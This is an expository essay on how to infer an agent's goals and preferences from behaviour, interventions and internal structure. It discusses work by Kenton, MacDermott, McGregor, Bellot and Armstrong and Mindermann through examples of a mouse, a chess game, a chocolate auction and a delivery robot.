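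If an experimenter picks up the mouse once and drops it on the left, this changes where the mouse ends up that time but teaches it nothing about the ice. Replacing the ice with sandpaper in every trial changes the mechanism, and the mouse can learn about that change. The procedure uses this second kind of change. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds everything else fixed, waits for the mouse to finish learning, and checks whether its decision rule has changed.

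A cheese-seeking mouse responds both to the chance of slipping and to the location of the cheese, so its final square and the cheese look equally like objectives. The experimenter can separate the two by breaking the link between them, for example with a dispenser that provides cheese in nine trials out of ten wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If it still adjusts so that it keeps ending up on the right-hand square, that square is an objective in itself.

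The procedure also checks that the mouse responds *because* its choice has consequences. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever direction it picks. A mouse that chooses in order to get cheese has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, but a mouse with a reflex to turn towards cheese will keep turning. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent with nothing at stake always picks the same one from a set of equally good rules, since otherwise it might switch for no reason. A variable counts as an objective if the decision rule still responds to the variable's mechanism after the experimenter cuts the variable off from everything it affects, but stops responding once the decision has no effects.

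This procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two of these are demanding. The agent has to choose optimally after every intervention, which no real mouse can do. The experimenter also has to be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, which few laboratories can manage. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also pick out things that aren't decisions.

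The test rules out accidental successes. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it fails the test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The bottle cap fails for the same reason. But a big enough lookup table passes, as the route planner's table with 1,000 rows would, because the result depends only on how behaviour changes.

Some rival objectives also can't be ruled out until somebody thinks of the right experiment. A mouse that seeks the smell of cheese follows the cheese wherever the experimenter moves it, just as a mouse that seeks the cheese itself does. Telling them apart takes an experiment such as putting odourless cheese on one side and a scented rag on the other, and a model with separate variables for cheese and smell. Kenton and colleagues explain that if the real objective is missing from the model, the procedure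 will instead label the variables that directly affect it as objectives. If the diagram omits the cheese, for example, the procedure labels the mouse's final square as its objective.

As with the route planner's Programs 1 and 4, we can't infer the units from the mouse's best choices, so cheese could be worth 1 point or 20. MacDermott and colleagues note that with only two outcomes, there are just three possible attitudes apart from units and zero points: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and not caring.

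### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler without changing the thermostat. The thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

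Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A policy that has stopped learning won't change when its actions start to have different effects, although training in the changed world would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the training process as the agent, and usually not the trained policy. They accept that this may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

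Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The mouse is then offered white cheese and a yellow wooden block. If it can learn over many trials, it will give up on the wood, and we will conclude that its objective is cheese. If its learning has stopped, it will go to the wood every time. The first result depends on what the mouse learns during the test, so only the second describes the mouse as it now is. We usually need the second to predict what a trained system will do after training ends.

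A frozen program can still pass the adaptation test if it takes a description of the world as input. The route planner's Program 1 switched plans as soon as it received the new map, without retraining. So the awkward verdict applies to frozen systems that cannot register the change.

A system's objective can also depend on where one draws its boundary. In a common reinforcement learning design, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to pick an action. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents here. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, and the critic minimises the squared error of that prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its objective. A coarser diagram that omits the critic's predictions has a single agent, which maximises reward. Both diagrams are accurate. A third diagram, which treats the critic as the only agent,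 looks reasonable but wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

### The case for prediction

A rival approach is to look for goals that help predict the system, rather than for its one true objective. This approach comes from Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act on them. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can make educated guesses about. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on how others interpret a person.

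Even if we talk about goals only because it is useful, the patterns involved are real enough to support predictions. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which a Martian charts the physical paths that lead to an event, while an Earthling predicts the event from what people believe and want. To anyone without the Earthling's strategy, the prediction's success would look miraculous. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes the similar point that explaining animals' behaviour by what they want groups together actions that a chemical explanation would treat as unrelated. A mouse that turns left on Monday, turns right on Tuesday and climbs over a box on Wednesday may use different muscles each time, but on all three days it is doing what it thinks will get it food.

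This view also doesn't require finding the goal inside the mouse. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defends comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Cutting open a chair won't reveal its centre of gravity, but we can use it to predict correctly when the chair will tip over. Some philosophers have attacked the comparison because they think centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others because they think centres of gravity are obviously real.

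Turning the stance into a measurement requires a way to score predictions. *Agents and Devices (2018)* proposes calculating the probability, from a particular observer's point of view, that a system is an agent rather than a device. Kenton and colleagues object that such an approach has little evidence to use when only a few behaviours are possible, and that it may count the lucky rock as an agent because it is based only on what a system actually does.

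MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gave the supermarket shopper a score earlier, works as follows for a single choice.

1. Pick a candidate utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for not getting it.
2. Work out the expected utility of each action. For the mouse these are 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left.
3. Build a family of predictions in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 this is a random guess, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. A negative β describes a system that tends to make the quantity smaller.
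4. Choose the β that best predicts what the system does, and compare the result with random guessing.

If π(a) is how often the system takes action a, P_β(a) is the prediction and n is the number of actions, the score is

max over β of Σ π(a) [log₂ P_β(a) − log₂ (1/n)]

The exponential form gives the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility. The prediction therefore assumes only the system's goal and how competently the system pursues it.

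Take a mouse that always heads right. As β grows, the predicted probability of right approaches 1, so the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. This is the maximum for a choice between two actions. (The shopper's maximum of 0.69 is the same quantity in natural logarithms.)

Now take a mouse that heads right 70% of the time, which has nothing to do with its 70% chance of cheese. The best prediction is also 70%, which requires exp(0.4β) = 0.7/0.3, or β ≈ 2.1. The score is

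0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12 bits

If cheese were worth 2 points, β would halve and the predictions would stay the same, so the score is correctly independent of the units of utility.

We can read the bits as evidence. Twenty choices by the first mouse make it about a million times likelier that the mouse is after the cheese than that it is guessing at random. If the second mouse heads right 14 times out of 20, the odds are only about 5 to 1. This graded answer is an advantage over the adaptation test, whose guarantee assumes that the mouse always chooses optimally.

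It is evidence against randomness, however, and "the mouse wants to be on the right" would also score 1 bit for the first mouse. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if all of a decision's influence on one variable passes through another, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. In the icy squares, the mouse's decision influences the cheese only through the mouse's position, so position scores at least as high as cheese. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify position as only a means to the cheese by cutting the link between the two, but this measure can't.

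Varying the cheese's position also helps to tell the two goals apart. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is on the left half of the time. A mouse that always heads right scores 0 for cheese and 1 bit for the right-hand square, while one that follows the cheese scores 1 bit for cheese and 0 for the right-hand square. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that looking at behaviour after interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a true goal from one that only correlated with it.

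### When every goal is a candidate

If we don't know the mouse's goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the best score. The more functions we allow, the higher the score can go. Once we allow every function of the mouse's own movements, any mouse with a fixed rule gets the maximum, because the candidates include the function that gives 1 to the moves its rule picks and 0 to all others.

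McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a stronger version. They describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal together, as an imagined environment that sometimes sends a success signal, and suppose that the system wants to succeed at least once. They prove that for every deterministic policy, there is an imagined environment in which that policy alone is best. In one such environment, any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible. They doubt that anyone would find this a fruitful explanation of a real agent, but concede that their framework can't rank explanations as better or more natural. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, questions whether this sort of method can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

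The same actions can also fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. In an example adapted from McGregor and colleagues, a mouse has a 90% chance of finding cheese at once and entering room X, where pressing button A brings more cheese. Otherwise it finds nothing and enters room Y, where only button B brings cheese. It can't tell which room it is in or whether it has already found cheese. A mouse that wants cheese at least once should always press B, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded. An onlooker who assumed that it wanted as much cheese as possible would instead conclude that it thought it was probably in room Y.

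MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by not letting candidate utilities reward the system's own actions. They mention penalising complicated utilities as an alternative. With the first approach, a system will look aimless if the candidate utilities omit the variable it is optimising, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal.

Even in a restricted set of candidates, the criterion that fits a policy best can differ from the one used to produce it. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They varied the goal from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for the actual reward in each version. They then scored that policy against the reward and against the best utility they could find with a small neural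 network.

| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a longer goal region, the fitted utility predicted the policy much better than the reward that had defined it. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour more precisely. The narrow goal is therefore better for someone who only needs to predict the policy in this grid. But if a wall blocked the nearest squares and the designers recomputed the policy, it would go to the other goal squares, as only the actual reward implies.

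This is probably the clearest case against identifying a planner's criterion with whatever best predicts its behavior in familiar surroundings. A defender of the predictive view can answer that the criterion should also predict what the mouse does when a square is blocked. That seems right to me, given what prediction is for, but it brings the view much closer to the adaptation test.

### Is following the cheese one rule or two?

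MacDermott and colleagues also object that Kenton and colleagues' result depends on how someone draws the model. The diagram has to label some variables as mechanisms, but nothing in the definition determines which ones. One person might treat the location of the cheese as a mechanism that the mouse learns about, and another as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees. The causal structure is essentially the same, but the procedure finds an agent only in the first diagram. The predictive score doesn't need anyone to label variables as mechanisms.

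The objection is a good one, and it applies to the word "adapt" as much as to the diagrams. When the cheese moves and the mouse follows it, we can say either that the mouse has switched from the rule "go right" to "go left", or that it has kept the rule "go towards the cheese" and received a different input. Abel and colleagues draw on a 1963 remark by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They argue that whether a policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour an observer chooses to treat as meaningful. They also cite Kenton and colleagues' own statement that discovering an agent depends on the choice of variables.

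However, the mouse goes left in both descriptions. The choice of diagram affects whether we call it an agent, but not whether it follows the cheese or stays with the right-hand square, which is the observation that distinguishes the two criteria. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also depends on a choice of variables, because someone must decide which things the candidate utilities can reward and how finely to divide them.

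### Known goal, unknown beliefs

Suppose observers agree that the mouse wants cheese and have watched it for years on ice. To predict what it will do on sand, they also need to know what it believes about sand. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observers can learn from past behaviour in this situation. They assume that the system maximises a known utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in its training environment.

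Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. The AI will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

Nothing changes for the original 40% of patients, but nobody has seen what the treatments do for the other 60% at the new blood pressure. Treatment 1 could therefore work for anything from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anything from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match all the training data. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 and an AI with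 the second will choose treatment 0, although the two behaved identically in training and have the same goal.

Observers can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than another decision's worst possible result. Let k be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure. At worst, treatment 1 works for only those patients, a share of k. At best, treatment 0 works for half of them and for all the others, a share of 0.5k + (1 − k). Treatment 1 is certain to be better when

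k > 0.5k + (1 − k), or k > 2/3

So the AI's choice would be predictable if 70% of training patients were at that level, but not if 40% were. Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails for a decision, some internal model fits the data and makes that decision at least as good as the alternatives.

If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but observers know nothing about how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The prediction is also less precise if the AI has learned its own criterion for health instead of the measured one. With the measured outcome, the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If we know only that the AI's own criterion is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82.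 If we know nothing about how the two are related, the range covers every possible value, from −1 to 1.

These limits apply to observers who can't run the new experiment. Watching the AI treat patients on the second drug would settle which treatment it prefers there, and Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments can narrow the range in advance. Amin and Singh's procedure for identifying rewards depends on the observer being free to choose the environments. It also assumes, among other things, that the agent maximises perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* doubts that the procedure's assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

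### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem arises before anyone collects data, when deciding what the goal is supposed to be. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It also might or might not come if it could claim the cheese now but eat it only later. As in their tennis match example, these cases involve a goal and the same goal with a condition added. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a model fits a system.

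Their questions about the mouse are easier to answer than this suggests, because most of them describe an experiment.

| Rival goals | Intervention | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| This cheese, or any cheese | Swap the piece while the mouse watches | Whether it goes to the new piece |
| Cheese, or an end to hunger | Put bread on the other side, or feed the mouse first | Whether it takes the bread, or still seeks cheese when full |
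| Eating it now, or having it for later | Lock the cheese in a clear box for an hour | Whether it still goes to the box |
| Cheese, or the protein in it | Separate the protein from the rest | Which part it goes to |
| Cheese, or cheese in this grid | Move the mouse to another grid | Whether it looks for cheese there |
| Cheese at 1 point, or cheese at 20 | None that changes only the world | Nothing in its best choices |

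A mouse that ignores cheese after a meal might want to end its hunger, or it might want cheese only when hungry. Offering it bread when it is hungry helps distinguish the two, since it should accept the bread if it wants to end its hunger but hold out for cheese if it wants cheese. Each result raises a finer question, but another experiment can usually test it.

The first pair also depends on what the mouse can detect. If a perfect copy replaces the cheese overnight, the mouse will treat the copy as the original, whether it wants that particular piece or any piece that seems like it. Telling a person about such a swap could reveal which they want. Someone who wants her grandmother's ring will react when she learns that the one in the drawer is a replica, even if she can't see any difference. A mouse can't be told, and if nothing it can sense or remember distinguishes the pieces, its search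 can't rank them differently. "This cheese" and "any cheese that seems like this one" would then describe the same ranking.

McGregor and colleagues describe a pair that is harder to tell apart. Someone may think that a jar holds seven biscuits and yet have no opinion about whether that number squared is 49, although both facts describe the same state of the jar. Likewise, a planner could rank jars by the number of biscuits or by its square. If the planner calculates correctly and only the order matters, both criteria give the same ranking however the jars are changed. But McGregor and colleagues suggest that how a system represents something may affect its delays and errors. A planner that squares each count might take longer or make different mistakes, so evidence about how it calculates could show which criterion it uses.

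Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about that kind of evidence too. They argue that different systems could implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so what an observer learns from one system's internals may not apply to another. They also trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

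The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The classifier's failure shows that this way of reading the weights didn't work, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's limitations might explain the failure, although they suspect a deeper reason. Giving each network examples from both tasks instead would probably reveal which one it had learned. A classifier of this sort also doesn't search through plans, so the result provides little evidence about whether one could find the scoring part of a system that does.

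Their general argument is stronger. Someone can always add a condition that no experiment has tested, such as "cheese, unless the moon is green", so no test will produce a complete statement of the mouse's goal. But this is also true of most things people measure. No finite set of trials rules out that a spring behaves differently under a green moon, and engineers still measure the stiffness of springs. The argument does establish that a statement of a goal has to leave some situations open, and that somebody has to choose which distinctions are worth testing.

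Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they propose watching systems in realistic simulations without trying to infer a goal. A simulation can show whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the bread, but somebody still has to interpret what it does. If the mouse walks past a piece of blue cheese, it may not want blue cheese, or it may not have recognised it as cheese. The experimenter can let it taste some and repeat the test. If the mouse then starts going to blue cheese, it may have learned that it is cheese, or it may have acquired a new taste.

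## A person's preferences, and a program with its labels removed

Ruth plays chess against her nephew. She takes a rook she could have left, and on her next turn she attacks when she could have defended her king. Her nephew then checkmates her. She probably wanted to win and missed the threat, but she may have wanted to let him win, or may not have cared who won.

Most methods for working out rewards from behaviour assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when the observer has to infer this too. They describe a person as a planner-reward pair, made up of a reward function R and a rule p that turns any reward function into a policy. The rule contains all of Ruth's skill, biases and blind spots. (They call p a "planner", but "planning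 rule" is less confusing because "planner" otherwise means a whole system.) A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

They also make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows exactly how the world works and what Ruth would do in every situation. Watching her for longer therefore can't teach the observer anything. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planning rule p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the rule that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

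Ruth's play is therefore compatible with wanting to win, wanting to lose, or wanting to finish with both knights on white squares. If an agent chooses optimally, observing it in well-chosen environments can remove most of the ambiguity about its rewards. Those observations wouldn't help here, because Ruth's policy already includes what she would do in all those environments.

### Three odd explanations of a lost game

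Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that anyone can construct from a policy without understanding the person at all. These are the pairs for Ruth's two moves.

| Pair | Take rook | Leave rook | Defend | Attack | Planning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Take the rook, then attack, whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Make the move with the highest immediate reward |
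| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Make the move with the lowest immediate reward |

In the indifferent pair, Ruth wants nothing and moves out of habit. In the greedy pair, which uses the 1-or-0 score that fits any policy, she is perfectly rational and wants to make exactly the moves she made. In the anti-greedy pair, she dislikes those moves and reliably does what she dislikes most. A table extended to every chess position would account for all her games.

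A more sensible pair might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a planning rule that looks two moves ahead and often overlooks threats to the king. But this pair has an opposite that fits equally well. For any planning rule p, define −p as the rule that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does whatever p would do. If we give −p the flipped reward −R, the two changes of sign cancel:

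−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

In this version, Ruth wants to lose, but she consistently picks the moves that seem least likely to make her lose. She rarely gets what she wants, and did so in this game only because she overlooked a threat. If R covers her whole life, −R reverses every preference she has. If she prefers tea to coffee and health to illness under R, then under −R she prefers coffee and illness but is extremely bad at getting them.

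Changing the sign was harmless in the maze program with the badly named variables, because we could see that the function minimised "my_utility" and interpret the variable accordingly. It is also harmless here as long as the reward function stays with its planning rule. But people often want to know someone's preferences so that they can help, which means taking the reward function and pursuing it by better methods. If the sign is wrong, they will work against what the person wants, as a chess coach would by teaching Ruth to lose.

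Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show how badly the helper could do. Suppose the possible results range from 0 to 10 on some reward function, and the helper's plan achieves 7. The plan falls 3 short of the best result if Ruth wants a high number, and 7 short if she wants a low one. These two shortfalls add up to 10 for any plan, so one of them must be at least 5. Applying this to the reward function with the widest range shows that, whatever the helper does, its shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

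### Does the simplest explanation win?

Saying that Ruth is trying to lose and failing seems needlessly complicated. Scientists also face many explanations that fit the same data, and they generally prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations won't reliably pick out a sensible pair.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument about the degenerate pairs has three steps.

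1. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planning rule to its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short.
2. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair also takes only a short instruction. For the indifferent pair, it is "ignore the reward and follow this policy", along with a reward of 0 for everything. For the greedy pair, it is "give 1 to the move this policy makes and 0 to any other", along with a loop that finds the highest number.
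3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the two instructions take a total of 300, then the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,300 bits. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair adds even fewer bits, since it requires only two minus signs.

What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the program "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes billions of characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if their conversions never add more than c bits, and they prove their result for languages where c is small enough. They argue that ordinary programming languages qualify because the conversions are simple. A reviewer for the NIPS 2018 conference objected that the constant in the submitted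 version might be large and asked for upper limits on it.

Small differences in length can still matter. If each extra bit halves the prior probability of an explanation, and the two minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed pair starts out about 1,000 times less likely than the original. But a language might have a built-in operation for finding the lowest value but not the highest. The sensible pair would then need the minus signs, and the explanation in which Ruth wants to lose would be simpler. There is no obvious reason why her preferences should depend on the choice of language.

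### Is the sensible explanation longer?

The proof shows only that the degenerate pairs come close to the minimum length. Simplicity clearly favours them only if the sensible pair is much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but most of their support for this is informal.

They first argue that a sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair describing a shopper would include all such details. The degenerate pairs contain none of them, because the shopper never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs and always makes one under the anti-greedy pair.

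They also argue that there are many ways to divide behaviour into preferences and mistakes. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, people disagree about which choices are rational in puzzles about gambling, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Specifying one sensible division therefore takes information that isn't in the policy. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour.

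The first argument shows that the sensible pair is long, but the policy is long too. Perhaps the shortest way to compute Ruth's moves is to simulate somebody who wants to win and overlooks certain threats. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain the same simulation. The argument from disagreement is better, because if 1,000 sensible pairs fit one policy, choosing among them takes about 10 bits. The long search is weaker evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

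So the claim that sensible pairs are much longer is plausible but unproven. The NIPS reviewer called an earlier form of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' explanation convincing enough to raise the paper's score. If the claim is false, simplicity might favour a sensible pair, but only by the few bits needed to turn a policy into a degenerate pair.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. A penalty for slowness doesn't affect the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. It seems to count against the greedy pair, which runs the whole policy 30 times to score 30 legal moves, but Armstrong and Mindermann speed that pair up by letting its planning rule read the reward function's code. If the code has the form "1 for whatever this policy does", the rule runs the policy once and copies the answer. Another proposal is to require the reward and the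 rule to be about equally complicated. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest gets around it.

### Six explanations of a chocolate bid

*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives a small example in which the information missing from behaviour can be counted. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The announcer mentions an irrelevant number, 60 or 0, and then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour".

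| Number mentioned | Bid for "sweet" milk chocolate | Bid for "sour" dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The number shifts each bid by €10, either because the bidder has an anchoring bias or because they enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard. The bidder also offers €10 more for milk chocolate than for dark, which has three possible explanations. They may value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30. They may value dark at €40 and milk at €30, but have a bias that adds €10 for the word "sweet" and subtracts €10 for "sour". Or they may have the same underlying taste for dark chocolate, but actually enjoy either kind more or less depending on the description. Two explanations of the first effect and three of the second give six combinations, so choosing among them requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't provide.

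*Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims that, in general, a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their whole policy. A reader doubted this because human behaviour contains a huge amount of information, much of it irrelevant to preferences. That's true, but recording a million of these bids would still leave all six explanations open.

Letting the bidder choose the number can separate a taste for matching it from anchoring bias, but only if we already assume some things about people. Someone who enjoys matching the number should choose 0 and enjoy making a low bid. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias should choose the price they already have in mind, and someone unaware of it might choose at random. *Toy model* argues that these predictions assume, for example, that people want to keep their money and can compensate for biases they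 know about. If the bidder chooses the price they have in mind, we can still call them perfectly rational by adding a taste for naming their true valuation whenever someone asks for a number. This looks contrived to us because we already know a lot about people, but an observer who starts with no assumptions has no reason to reject it.

### Which assumptions would be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which preferences are likely. They still see room for progress, because people often agree about each other's preferences and so must already share such assumptions. A few of these might be enough to infer the rest from data.

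An observer who knows one half of the pair can learn something about the other from behaviour. If we assume that a tennis player wants to win, for example, we can infer from where she aims her serves which side she thinks is her opponent's weaker one. Without that assumption, we couldn't use the same serves to establish both that she wants to win and which side she thinks is weaker.

Observers might also assume that people become better at getting what they want. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's earlier statement of the result, imagined a toddler who can see a cupcake and a cricket. The toddler eats the cricket and cries, but after many repetitions reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. Under this assumption, the change is evidence that the toddler prefers the cupcake. Similarly, if Ruth wins more often as she practises, she probably wants to win. The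 assumption could mislead us about an acquired taste, however, because the preference itself changes with practice.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) works out what this sort of assumption provides. Suppose observers know only that the agent is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, they can infer only which action it prefers in each state. To learn how it ranks the actions it rejects, they need a stronger assumption, such as that it is Boltzmann-rational (noisy, but likelier to pick better actions). That assumption limits the error in the estimated rewards, and the limit depends on how often the agent visits each state. But an agent could be perfectly Boltzmann-rational only if it estimated all the values perfectly, which people don't.

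A third approach combines several sources of information. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, hopes that a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", might teach an algorithm to use psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences. Without those examples, the algorithm treats a psychology paper as just more behaviour and learns only that somebody typed it. In his pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise. Anchoring looks formally much like a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias, so learning about one bias may not help the algorithm recognise another.

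In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone might eat biscuits at midnight and disapprove of it the next morning. If the preference is the same both times, a difference in bias must explain why the action and the judgment disagree. An algorithm given data on both could then need fewer labelled examples, though Martin expected it would still need some.

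The suggestion should help with biases that affect actions and approval differently, but not with a bias that affects both in the same way. It also assumes that the person's preferences didn't change overnight. Ruth may insist after the game that she wanted to win, but her words are also part of her policy, so the reversed pair can explain them as another failure to get what she wants. We can reject that explanation by assuming that people at least sometimes tell the truth about their wishes, which is very reasonable but doesn't follow from simplicity.

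### Looking at Alice's code

Planner-reward pairs with the same policy make different predictions about what happens if the reward changes. If Ruth came to want a draw, she would start playing for one under the sensible pair, while under the indifferent pair she would play exactly as before. To test this, someone would have to find the part of her that contains the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how looking inside might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, a full house with three kings and two tens. Bob can beat it only if he holds both remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win his money, or she may have the exact opposite goal in this hand, because she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by letting him win a lot of hers.

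Suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if the estimate is *below* 50%. Both call here, but the goal seems to be making money in the first version and having Bob win in the second. We can tell them apart by reading the code, as long as the variable called P_win really is an estimate of Alice's chance of winning.

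Armstrong followed his essay with another, also called *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a system:

- **Black-box knowledge** is knowing its policy, or what it would do in any situation.
- **White-box knowledge** is knowing its algorithm, including which parts affect which, but not what the parts mean.
- **Structured white-box knowledge** is knowing the algorithm and having correct labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" on its parts.

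Each level leaves the next one open. Several algorithms can produce the same policy, for example because one of them does extra calculations that never affect the output. Armstrong thinks that simplicity is a very effective way of choosing between algorithms, but not between ways of labelling one. (For a neural network, somebody also has to map an algorithm onto it first.)

Philosophers had earlier disagreed about what evidence an interpreter should be allowed to use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts Donald Davidson, whose interpreter must infer a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, with David Lewis, whose interpreter may use every physical fact about the person. Chalmers adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the algorithm, its internal states and relevant facts about the surroundings. This is roughly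 Armstrong's problem of getting from the white box to the labels.

### Moving the labels

Suppose somebody prints the code of the delivery robot's Program 1 and replaces every name with a random letter. Part K contains two numbers for each plan: 4 and 1 for plan A, 6 and 1 for plan B, and 3 and 0 for plan C. Part L contains −1 and 10. Part M multiplies each plan's numbers by the corresponding numbers in L, adds the results and picks the plan with the highest total. Messages from the depot can change K or L.

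Anyone who knows the robot can see that K contains beliefs about the length of each plan and whether it delivers a parcel, while L contains the points for each step and each delivery. But Armstrong's diagram shows only that observations feed into "beliefs" and "preferences", and that both feed into an "action selector", so other ways of labelling the program fit the diagram just as well.

| Labelling | Beliefs | Preferences | Action selector |
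|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | K | L | M |
| Swapped | L | K | M |
| Selector absorbs the rest | A wire | A wire | K, L and M |
| Preferences absorb the rest | A wire | K, L and most of M | The step that picks the highest total |

Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves every arrow in place. The third labelling matches the indifferent pair almost exactly, because two of the boxes only pass messages on and the action selector does all the processing. The fourth corresponds to the greedy pair. Armstrong notes that when one box does the job of all the others, nobody has to specify the boundaries between the parts, so a preference for short descriptions tends to favour this kind of labelling.

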